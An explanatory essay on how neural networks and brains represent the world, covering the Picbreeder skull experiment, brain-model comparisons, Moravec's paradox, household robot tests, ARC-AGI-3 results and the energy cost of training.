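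The pictures of the hidden neurons looked very different in the two networks. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted through the later ones. It used only 24 distinct patterns, with separate neurons for features such as the outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons showed irregular patches of fine detail. The two sides of the skull came from different patterns, which combined into a symmetric image only at the output.

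The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the bred apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained skull network distorted the image without producing any recognisable variation on a skull.

Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for each side of the skull. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other, so that changing the size of the trained apple also changes its stem. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and independent features stay separate. They hypothesize that conventional training towards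 a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, perhaps even in large language models.

The contrast held for all three images, for networks with a more standard kind of neuron, and when many weights were changed at once in random directions. This last test matters because looking at single neurons or weights would miss an orderly representation spread across many neurons.

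### People did the selecting

The experiment is weak evidence about natural selection, because people chose the parents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Picbreeder's visitors favoured symmetry early on because people find regular patterns beautiful and sense that they can lead to something more interesting. Some of the order in the bred networks may therefore have come from human brains. The researchers also call pictures a toy domain and do not argue that Picbreeder's method is better than conventional training.

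They also don't blame SGD itself. In an earlier experiment, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without anyone choosing parents. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming at a fixed target is a large part of the problem, whichever search algorithm is used.

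Picbreeder's visitors did not set out to make a skull. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything resembled a face, and every later image in the line could inherit it. Gradient descent was applied directly to reproducing the skull and could match the pixels without finding a common rule for the two sides. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) makes the related theoretical argument that many different internal arrangements fit the training data equally well, so a loss that rewards fit cannot favour the orderly ones.

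Training a network on a single image also does little to make it learn what skulls have in common. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight and so on, to see whether it eventually switches to a unified representation.

Their evidence about language models is less direct. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. If it had one general mechanism for adding, the kind of object should not have mattered. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. It may have acquired a single mechanism for adding, or enough separate ones to cover every case that people have tried, and we cannot tell which from its answers alone. Researchers who looked inside a later model, Claude, found that it added 36 and 59 partly through a rough rule for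 numbers near 40 and 50.

### Tidier networks from gradient descent

If conventional training produces disorderly representations because the loss ignores order, adding order to the loss might help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried this with a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer. Two of the researchers, Stanley and Joel Lehman, also worked on the skull experiment. The method repeats four steps:

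1. The main network processes a batch of examples, and the researchers record the activity of its neurons. They rescale the recordings so that the main network can't make them simpler just by making them weaker.
2. The organizer squeezes each recording through a very narrow layer, often only two numbers wide, and tries to rebuild the original from what is left. It can do this well only if the recording follows some regular pattern.
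3. Gradient descent adjusts the main network to reduce L = L_task + λL_rebuild, where L_task is its ordinary error, L_rebuild is the organizer's error in rebuilding the recordings, and λ sets how much the second error counts.
4. The organizer then trains only on the parts that it already rebuilds best. If it trained on everything, it would adapt to the main network's disorder instead of pushing the main network to become more orderly.

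When Sheppard and colleagues trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, the organizer produced more symmetric neurons and clearer butterfly features than ordinary gradient descent did. But the results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

The researchers then measured the effect on a task with definite answers. They trained small transformers on division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 1/2 equals 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. There are 9,312 problems, and the networks trained on half of them. A network soon memorises the training half but may keep failing the other half for tens of thousands of steps before it quite suddenly gets nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

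All the networks in the table were also trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. The figures are medians over eight runs. A network counted as generalising once it solved at least 99 percent of the unseen problems.

| What the organizer compressed | Steps to generalise | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (weight decay only) | 98,000 | – |
| One neuron's activity across many problems | 48,000 | 2.0 |
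| A whole layer's activity on one problem | 31,000 | 3.2 |
| A whole layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 | 7.5 |
| One attention link across many problems | 8,000 | 12.3 |

Attention determines how much a transformer uses each earlier symbol when it computes an answer. Compressing attention gave the largest gains, while compressing the activity of single neurons, which is closest to tidying the pictures in the skull experiment, gave the smallest. The connection between orderly neurons and faster learning therefore seems fairly weak.

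Two other details make the result less impressive. An organizer whose random weights were never trained still gave speed-ups of 2.4 and 3.0 when it compressed whole layers, so part of the benefit comes from having any narrow bottleneck. The table also measures speed-up in steps, but each step takes more computation with an organizer. Without weight decay, the best organizer cut the median number of steps to generalisation from 1,255,000 to 11,000, but two of its eight runs had not generalised after 4 million steps.

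Kumar and colleagues had suggested that orderly representations might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Sheppard and colleagues' work changes that argument considerably, because they improved the representation by changing the loss while keeping gradient descent, the fixed target and the network's layout. They have so far tested the method only on small networks.

### Transformers that keep separate things apart

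Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that ordinary training can produce an orderly representation without anything imposing that order. They generated sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols and the other two each produced one of four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations. The transformer saw each combination as a single token and had to predict the next one. Nothing in the tokens themselves indicated that there were five processes.

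For each process, two numbers are enough to describe what the past reveals about its future. A network could track every combination of the five processes together, which would take

3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions,

or it could track each process separately, which would take only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in activity. Tracking the combinations would have needed 135 for the same share. The dimensions for different processes were also nearly at right angles, so a change in one process had little effect on the representation of the others. Larger transformers, with enough room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

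The researchers next replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the five processes, because a token that may be random is less reliable evidence about all of them, so tracking each process separately loses useful information. The transformers still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They stayed there when there was little noise but gradually added dimensions when there was more, which improved their predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards separating the world into parts, and describe this as a reason for optimism about the models' representations.

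The difference from the skull result probably has a lot to do with the data. The five processes appeared in every combination, so keeping them separate made prediction easier from the start, whereas a single picture of a skull never shows the mouth moving while the eyes stay still. The two experiments also measured different things. Shai and colleagues examined the network's activity but did not test the effect of altering its weights, so the calculations behind a tidy representation could still be fractured.

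These results make it hard to defend the claim that gradient descent always produces disorder. It remains plausible that disorder is likely where the data is too sparse to show which features vary independently. Large language models train on a lot of text about common subjects and very little about rare ones, so the same model could contain both ordered and disordered representations. Sheppard and colleagues cite evidence for each. Researchers have found simple geometric structures for counting, colours and days of the week inside language models, yet GPT-5's ability to follow instructions dropped by 18.3 percent when someone reworded a prompt without changing its meaning.

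### The case that networks and brains converge

Evolution and gradient descent could also arrive at similar mechanisms even if no one intended them to. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, explains the intuition that a learner can misrepresent the world in many ways if it has few samples, but only one arrangement fits once it has enough. In 2025, researchers matched the representations of a text network to those of an image network without using any captioned pictures to link them. Other researchers dispute that the principle always holds.

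Huh and colleagues speculated that the brain's visual system is another case of this convergence. The usual evidence comes from predicting brain activity. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then look for weights w that make

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

as close as possible to a neuron's response, where a₁ to aₙ are the activities of the network's units. They then test the formula on new pictures. Since 2014, networks trained to recognise objects have predicted neurons deep in the visual cortex fairly well by this method, although nobody had trained them to resemble a brain.

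*Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which transformer language models predicted nearly all of what was predictable in principle about the brain's response to sentences. A 2024 reanalysis attributed much of this success to how the researchers had split the data into training and test sets. Brain measurements taken close together in time resemble each other, so if one is in the training set and its neighbour is in the test set, a model can predict the second without representing anything about language.

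Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded electrical activity directly from the brains of people listening to a 30-minute podcast. Neuroscience News reports that brain activity after each word followed the order of the layers in the language models GPT-2 and Llama 2. Early responses matched the shallow layers, which represent simple features of words, and later responses matched the deeper layers, which combine words with their context. Goldstein told HealthDay, in *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words*, that the brain and the models seem to converge on a similar step-by-step process even though they are built differently.

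Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026) summarises a study in which Andrea de Varda and colleagues used multilingual language models to predict activity in the brain's language areas in speakers of 21 languages. A formula fitted to speakers of some languages also predicted responses in speakers of languages not used in the fitting. The models apparently capture something about meaning that brains also represent, since the shared element can't be the sound or spelling of particular words.

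### Sentences with the same words

Most sentences that differ in meaning also differ in vocabulary. A model could therefore predict brain activity by representing which words appear, without representing how they fit together. In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote 108 sentences to separate meaning from vocabulary, including "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

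Thirty people read each sentence four times in a powerful brain scanner. For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the sentences were in each of several computer models. They then measured how closely the ranking of pairs by brain similarity matched the ranking from each model, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

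Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain. But the sentences came in six groups of 18, and those in the same group shared most of their words. The results were very different for the 918 pairs within groups. These are the average correlations for the brain's language areas.

| Model | Correlation within groups |
|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 |
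| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between concepts | 0.047 |
| Word meanings sorted by role in the sentence | 0.070 |

The transformers did much better than the model that ignored word order, but worse than the two that explicitly represented who did what to whom. They tended to represent sentences with swapped roles as nearly the same, whereas brain patterns for these sentences were more distinct. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found something similar in four language models without using brain scans. Some attention components tracked who did what to whom, but these roles affected the models' overall sentence representations much less than they affected people's similarity judgements.

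The brain study is good evidence that the tested transformers and the brain arrange these sentences differently, but even the best correlation was only 0.070. More puzzlingly, people's own ratings of how similar the sentences were had almost no correlation with the brain patterns. People understand who brought whom, so a low score on this measure can't show that a system lacks that understanding.

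The choice of transformers also limits the conclusion. The five transformers were mostly older models that turn a sentence into a single list of numbers, not current chatbots. As Dolan notes, the researchers used GPT-4 to label the roles for their most successful model. A large language model could therefore identify who did what to whom accurately enough for the researchers to build the model that best matched the brain.

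### Testing the match in both directions

Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Canada found a flaw in the usual way of comparing vision networks with brains, which is to test whether a network can predict the activity of neurons. The group also tested whether neurons can predict the activity of the network, according to InternetUA's report on the study (2026). They used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and another 300 images of the same objects in styles such as line drawings.

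The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' internal units poorly. This can happen if, for example, a network computes 1,000 features and the brain uses only 100 of them. A formula that predicts the neurons from the network can use the 100 shared features and ignore the rest, so the network predicts the neurons well. The neurons would predict the other 900 features poorly because nothing in the brain corresponds to them.

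Recordings cover a tiny fraction of an animal's neurons, which could also explain why the reverse prediction, from neurons to network, fails. But the researchers found no such asymmetry when they predicted one brain's activity from another's, so sparse recording is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The networks seem to recognise objects partly through features that brains don't use. The work appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence, according to Pudhari News' *AI Human Brain Study* (2026).

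Another way to expose hidden differences between networks and brains is to use a network to control a brain's neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment with leading vision models that had seemed to predict monkey neurons equally well. Researchers used each model to design images that should make neurons fire at chosen levels, then showed the images to monkeys. Some models controlled the neurons better than others. A model can predict a neuron's firing from features that merely accompany the ones the neuron responds to, but a designed image can contain one without the other.

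Murphy (2026) argues in *No country for old linguists* that a match between a language model and the brain can rule out some explanations of how the brain works, but does not identify the mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce matching representations. Murphy was replying to Samuel Nastase and colleagues, who suggested that language models may share computational principles with the brain. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

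Overall, the evidence supports partial convergence. Networks and brains share some representations, probably because both deal with the same world or the same languages. The York results suggest that the networks also use a good deal that brains do not.

### When the mechanism makes a difference

If two systems gave the same answer to every possible input and never changed, the difference between their mechanisms would have no effect on capability. A memorised table of the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries and gives the same answers for those pairs as adding column by column. The difference matters only when someone needs to add three-digit numbers or work in base 9. Column addition works unchanged for larger numbers and needs only a new carrying rule for base 9, while the table is useless for both.

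Real tests cover a small part of what a system might encounter, so unfamiliar inputs can reveal differences between systems that score equally. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, 2026) compared people, neurons in the monkey visual cortex and many networks on videos that disrupted the appearance of objects but preserved their motion. People and the monkey neurons did well, while most networks trained to recognise videos did not. Networks that learn by predicting their input, such as V-JEPA, did better, and their representations matched the monkey neurons most closely. During each viewing, the neurons' responses shifted from reflecting an object's appearance to reflecting its motion, and none of the networks reproduced this shift.

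Kumar and colleagues expected fractured representations to do the most damage at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little data to learn from. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, January 2026) built on this idea and argued that AI still lacked creative power. Budd and Scarfe accepted that a different mechanism can work, but thought that current AI's mechanisms were too shallow to cope with real novelty. The mathematical proofs from later that year count heavily against the strong form of this prediction. But they don't show that the models' representations are orderly, because a long search can compensate for a poor representation when an automatic checker rejects the failures.

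Mechanisms also affect later learning. If a network adds numbers one way for physics and another way for accounting, correcting one method will not correct the other. In the skull experiment, small changes to the bred network's weights often produced another plausible skull, which a search could build on. Small changes to the trained network's weights mostly damaged the output, which suggests that a search would have more difficulty building on it.

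Large pretrained models do not seem to behave like the trained skull in this respect, since many of Gan and Isola's random changes improved them on some task. This evidence is only suggestive, because part of the gain came from better formatting. A direct test would take two networks with equal scores, one orderly and one fractured, and measure how much training each needs to learn something new without losing what it can already do. Neither Kumar's nor Sheppard's team has reported such a test.

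Two systems with equal overall scores may fail on different problems. Suppose each gets 10 percent of its answers wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 percent of problems, so comparing their answers will expose most of the mistakes. If they share a mechanism and fail together, the comparison won't expose any. A network that works differently from a person can therefore be a better check on human judgement than a perfect imitation of a brain, but people will also find its mistakes harder to anticipate.

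Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) reports that an illusion shifts where primate brains represent an object, but has no such effect on vision networks. The networks represent the image more accurately. The researchers attribute the brain's error to processing that depends on what the animal has just seen, which presumably helps it follow a changing scene.

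A shared evolutionary history does not guarantee shared errors either. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses experiments in which monkeys learned to sort pictures into categories. The monkeys could apply many rules, such as the distinction between animate and inanimate things, to new pictures, but they failed with categories that depend on human culture. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. Monkey brains are much more like human brains than any artificial network is, so the difference between monkeys and people in this task probably comes largely from what people learn from each other.

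## Abilities in which animals still lead

By the 1980s, computers played strong chess, but no robot could cross a cluttered room as easily as a toddler. Hans Moravec explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). Natural selection has refined sensing and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both very well and hardly notice the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. A machine therefore has a lower standard to meet in reasoning like a person than in walking like one.

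In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. He worked out how much arithmetic a computer needs to keep up with a human retina and scaled the result up to the whole brain, which gave ten trillion operations a second, equal to ten thousand Cray supercomputers. At arithmetic, however, he concluded that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person. William Shanks spent several years calculating pi by hand to 707 digits, and a mistake made every digit past the 527th wrong. In 1989, a new computer calculated more than a billion digits during a few months of testing.

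Symbolic thought seems to be very recent. Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, date it to between 100,000 and a million years ago, whereas multicellular life is two billion years old. They argue that it arrived late because it was difficult to evolve. Their simulations suggest that it needed two separate changes in the same organism. One allowed brains to represent relations in which both things can vary, such as "x fits inside y". The other allowed them to match one set of relations to another, as a physicist does when applying an equation to a falling stone. If so, engineers can easily provide what was hard for evolution to reach, because every programming language already has variables and relations.

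### What the explanation predicts

Moravec's explanation predicts that the older an ability is, the harder it should be for machines, and researchers can test this. The famous examples are a poor test because they became famous for fitting the prediction. Few people remark on abilities that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both.

A fair test of whether older abilities are harder for machines also has to decide how old each ability is before looking at the scores. Loading a dishwasher, for example, combines grasping, which is tens of millions of years old, with the use of a nineteenth-century invention. Researchers who date such a task after seeing which part the robot gets wrong can choose the age that confirms the prediction.

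### Chores in unfamiliar homes

Housework needs sight, balance and skilled hands, which all evolved long ago. On September 17, 2026, the American company Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a neural network that controls its humanoid robots. Figure tested the robots in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that they had never entered. In each trial, a robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold a towel and put it in a basket, or make a bed. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that partial success earned no credit and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

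Figure had trained the robots on the same three chores in other places. The test therefore measures whether a skill carries over to new rooms and objects, but not whether a robot can work out a new chore. Some competitors deny that the skills carry over at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). A success rate of 56 percent is also too low for a household. If failures were independent, a robot asked to do three chores would finish all of them only about 18 percent of the time.

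Robots do better where the surroundings change less. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that an older Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in 2025, or about 72 parts an hour. BMW had put up extra barriers and partitions around the robot.

Another American company, Physical Intelligence, has focused on robots that can handle varied tasks and settings. Its 2025 system, π0.5, could work in entirely new environments, though the company called it far from perfect. Its *π0.7* (2026) described a system that recombined skills from different tasks to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances and to fold laundry with a type of robot for which it had no laundry data.

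*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 25, 2026) describes a newer test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

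The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. The average hides very uneven results:

- Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package.
- GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.
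- In 90 attempts by all the models to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.
- No model finished with even one item of laundry in the washing machine.

Walking was one of Moravec's main examples of a skill that machines lacked, but here it was the skill they performed most reliably. Machines now struggle mostly with using their hands, especially when objects bend or have to fit into awkward spaces. Simulation leaves out worn motors and dirty cameras, so success in simulation is weaker evidence than success in a real home, though failure in simulation is as informative as failure in a home.

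### Learning an unfamiliar game

Animals quickly learn their way around new places. Hummel and Heaton point out that a cat in a strange room knows at once which surfaces it can walk on and where it could hide. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, tests an abstract version of this ability. The games have no instructions or stated goal, so a player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning.

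The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the games, had 458 members of the public play them in San Francisco, with one attempt at each game. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, which means that at least two people beat each one. But on the 25 games with published results, players beat the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten players beat one of those games, while only 2 of 14 beat another.

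A score of 100 percent requires an AI to complete every level in no more moves than the median person who completed it. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78 percent for GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and 99.95 percent for GPT-6 on September 2. GPT-6.2 reached 100 percent on November 17.

Part of the rise came from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 improved when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress long records of play. In one game, no leading model had got past the first of six levels under the standard conditions, but GPT-5.6 solved all six with the new settings.

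The highest scores still depend on arrangements of this kind. Under the standard conditions, a model can carry only its written notes from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra drops from 100 percent under special conditions to 70.3 percent under standard ones. The standard conditions make it easier to compare companies, but the special ones are probably fairer to the models as learners, because a person playing the game doesn't forget all unwritten thoughts after each move.

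The number of moves matters because a machine could win by trying everything. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI. Machines have therefore caught up with people at learning small games from little experience.

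GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games very differently from the way a cat learns. It turned each game into a code of its own, recording where the controls were, how objects affected each other and which commands to give in what order. In effect, it used symbolic thought in place of the older ability to explore. This approach suits ARC-AGI-3 because the games have few rules and the rules are fixed. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A crumpled shirt, for example, has too many possible shapes to describe in a few symbols.

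### Learning after release

Practice changes the connections in an animal's brain, so a dog that learns its way around a new house can still find its bed a year later. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, which Sutton and Javed regard as the main defect of current systems.

The best recent agents retain what they learn by writing it down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 percent on a public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agent never trains on the test games. As it plays, it tests ideas in short bursts of moves and stores confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files that remain available when its prompt fills up.

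Models can learn by keeping files, and over a few hours that can be enough. This is a considerable advance since the spring, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models could beat a level without learning the game, and so failed to apply what had worked.

Notes work less well for skills that nobody can put into words, such as Sutton's example of the muscle movements needed to say "Paris". A program can store some movements, which may be how GPT-6.2 Astra mastered the cart. But after five practice sessions with unlimited note-taking, the models had not put any socks into a washing machine. This doesn't prove that changing their parameters would have helped, since they may have seen the cloth badly or had too little practice.

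These tests also last hours or days, whereas animals keep learning for years. Over that time, an agent's notes would multiply, go out of date and contradict each other, and the agent would have to pick the right ones to consult. Animals therefore probably still lead in lasting learning, but nobody has measured this lead nearly as well as their lead in handling objects.

### Age compared with performance

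The table lists these abilities alongside some that machines have mastered. The ages are rough and refer to the general ability rather than any particular task.

| Ability | Approximate age in years | Machines in late 2026 | Fits the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects by sight | over 500 million | about as good as people on ordinary photographs | no |
| Learning that lasts | over 500 million | mostly notes and files | yes |
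| Walking on land | about 370 million | succeeded in every simulated episode | no |
| Exploring unfamiliar surroundings | hundreds of millions | better than the typical person in simple games | no |
| Grasping and handling objects | over 50 million | 56 percent of chores in unfamiliar homes | yes |
| Recognising speech | hundreds of thousands, but hearing is far older | close to people on clear recordings | depends on the date |
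| Chess and formal mathematics | thousands | better than nearly everyone | yes |

Machines do well at three of the five oldest abilities, so age alone is a poor guide to which old abilities remain difficult. The order of progress also doesn't fit well with the idea that older abilities are harder for machines. Networks could recognise ordinary photographs about as well as people roughly ten years before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. That comparison is a little unfair, since it sets an everyday visual task against a problem no expert had solved.

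Moravec's prediction holds up best for abilities that people developed recently, such as arithmetic and chess. Computers overtook people at arithmetic first, and at chess long before they could see well. His explanation of why people are bad at these things is also still plausible. His claim that older abilities are hard for machines was too broad, because an ability that evolution refined over a long time isn't always hard to learn from examples.

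### More data for robots

A rival explanation is that machines do well at whatever people have recorded. The internet contains enormous numbers of photographs, transcribed recordings, chess games and proofs, but few records of how hands move and almost none of how hard they grip. On this view, vision was easier to reproduce than handling objects because people had taken so many photographs, and how long ago each ability evolved doesn't matter.

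To obtain the missing records, Figure is paying people to film themselves doing chores. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore*, reports that the company is spending a billion dollars on this over a year. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure collects about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. A child would need eleven and a half years of 12-hour days to experience that much. In 2025, Figure's *Scaling Helix* studied the effect of increasing a robot's demonstration data from 10 to 60 hours.

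In the 30-home test, Figure compared two networks with the same design, settings and chore data. The one that began with random parameters completed 9 percent of the trials, while the one first pretrained on the films of human behaviour completed 56 percent. This gap is evidence for the data explanation over most of the others, because the robot's body and the evolutionary age of grasping were the same for both networks. No single test chore made up more than 1.9 percent of the films, so most of the benefit probably came from seeing human activity in general rather than the test chores in particular.

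The network that scored 9 percent had no pretraining at all, so pretraining on any large body of visual data might have produced some of the improvement. Figure's previous system, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on images and text. Testing a third network, pretrained on ordinary images and text, would show how much the films of human behaviour added.

Figure also trained four networks on increasing amounts of film, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement by a regular amount. The researchers used the smaller runs to predict the result of the largest one to within 0.54 percent of the total improvement. The same kind of regularity encouraged developers to build larger language models. However, Figure has not shown that the share of finished chores rises as smoothly as prediction error falls.

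Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that robot networks with one billion parameters soon stopped improving as they were trained on more data, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* found that robots gained most from human video when their earlier training covered a wide variety of tasks, scenes and robot bodies.

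A lack of recorded data only partly explains why animals still lead. Video is plentiful, yet models trained on it are much less accurate than people at judging whether physical events are possible. Where data is scarce, the shortage matters mainly because networks need so much of it, as they do with language. A child learns to pick up toys with far less. Evolution may therefore explain why animals need less experience, even if networks can catch up when given enough recordings.

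### Rewards and bodies

Training robots to do housework is difficult mainly because each attempt takes time and labor. A failed proof wastes almost none of either, but a real robot may take minutes to make a bed, and someone then has to unmake it. The lack of checkable rewards is a smaller obstacle, since a program can easily check whether a towel is in a basket or a dish is in a rack. Artificial Analysis scored its simulated tasks this way.

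Engineers commonly train robots to walk by reinforcement learning in simulators, where thousands of copies can fall over at once without damage. Rigid legs on hard ground are fairly easy to simulate, but cloth and skin are much harder, so robots can't practice handling laundry in simulation as easily. An explanation based on rewards and ease of practice therefore accounts for why walking has been easier to train than handling laundry, while the evolutionary age of the abilities does not.

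Robots' hands may also not be good enough. Most lack the dense touch sensors and soft skin of human hands. Letting a person operate the robot tests this directly. If the person can do a chore through the robot's own cameras and fingers, its body is adequate and the problem is its control. Companies already rely on human operators. Salvador reports that buyers of NEO, a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X, can schedule a remote expert to supervise tasks it can't yet do alone. A partner company that uses models from Physical Intelligence in its customers' robots also has a remote team that intervenes. For at least some tasks, then, better control would be enough. Published success rates for human operators in Figure's 30 homes would show how many.

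### Energy

Brains have a large lead in energy efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so over 32 years it uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours (2 × 10^10 joules).

Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed and draws 700 watts. Suppose that a training run of 10^26 FLOP keeps such chips at 40 percent of full speed. The energy needed is

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) × 700 ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 joules,

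or 49 million kilowatt-hours, nearly 9,000 times what the brain used. If Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain is right, the run does 100 times as many operations and the chip uses about 90 times as much energy for each. Newer chips narrow the gap. A developer can also copy a trained model to any number of machines, while every child has to learn separately.

The brain also uses less energy. Volunteers attempted about nine ARC-AGI-3 games in a 90-minute session, in which a brain uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, or 0.0033 per game. Frieder's system ran for nine hours on a graphics card that can draw 600 watts, or 5.4 kilowatt-hours at full power. Even if the run had covered all 135 games, that would be 0.04 kilowatt-hours per game, 12 times as much as the brain used.

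Neither energy nor computing speed explains why machines fail at laundry. The language models in the simulated tests failed even though they didn't have to run on a robot's battery, and a single H100 performs a hundred times the ten trillion operations a second that Moravec thought a whole brain needed. Energy does limit how much computing hardware a robot can carry, particularly if handling objects takes larger networks, as Generalist AI's results suggest.

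### Observations that would separate the explanations

If robots complete more chores in unfamiliar homes as they are trained on more video, and eventually become reliable, the main obstacle was a shortage of data. If their success rate levels off at, say, 70 percent while people operating the same robots reach 95 percent, the robots probably lack something that video doesn't contain, such as touch, practice or an inherited prior. If the human operators also level off at 70 percent, the problem is the robots' hands.

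Evolutionarily recent abilities that people have hardly recorded would be another useful test, because they should be easy for machines if difficulty depends on an ability's age, but hard if it depends on a lack of data. ARC-AGI-4 may soon provide such a test. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release it in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. The ability to invent such ideas is probably as recent as symbolic thought, but by definition nobody has written the answers down.
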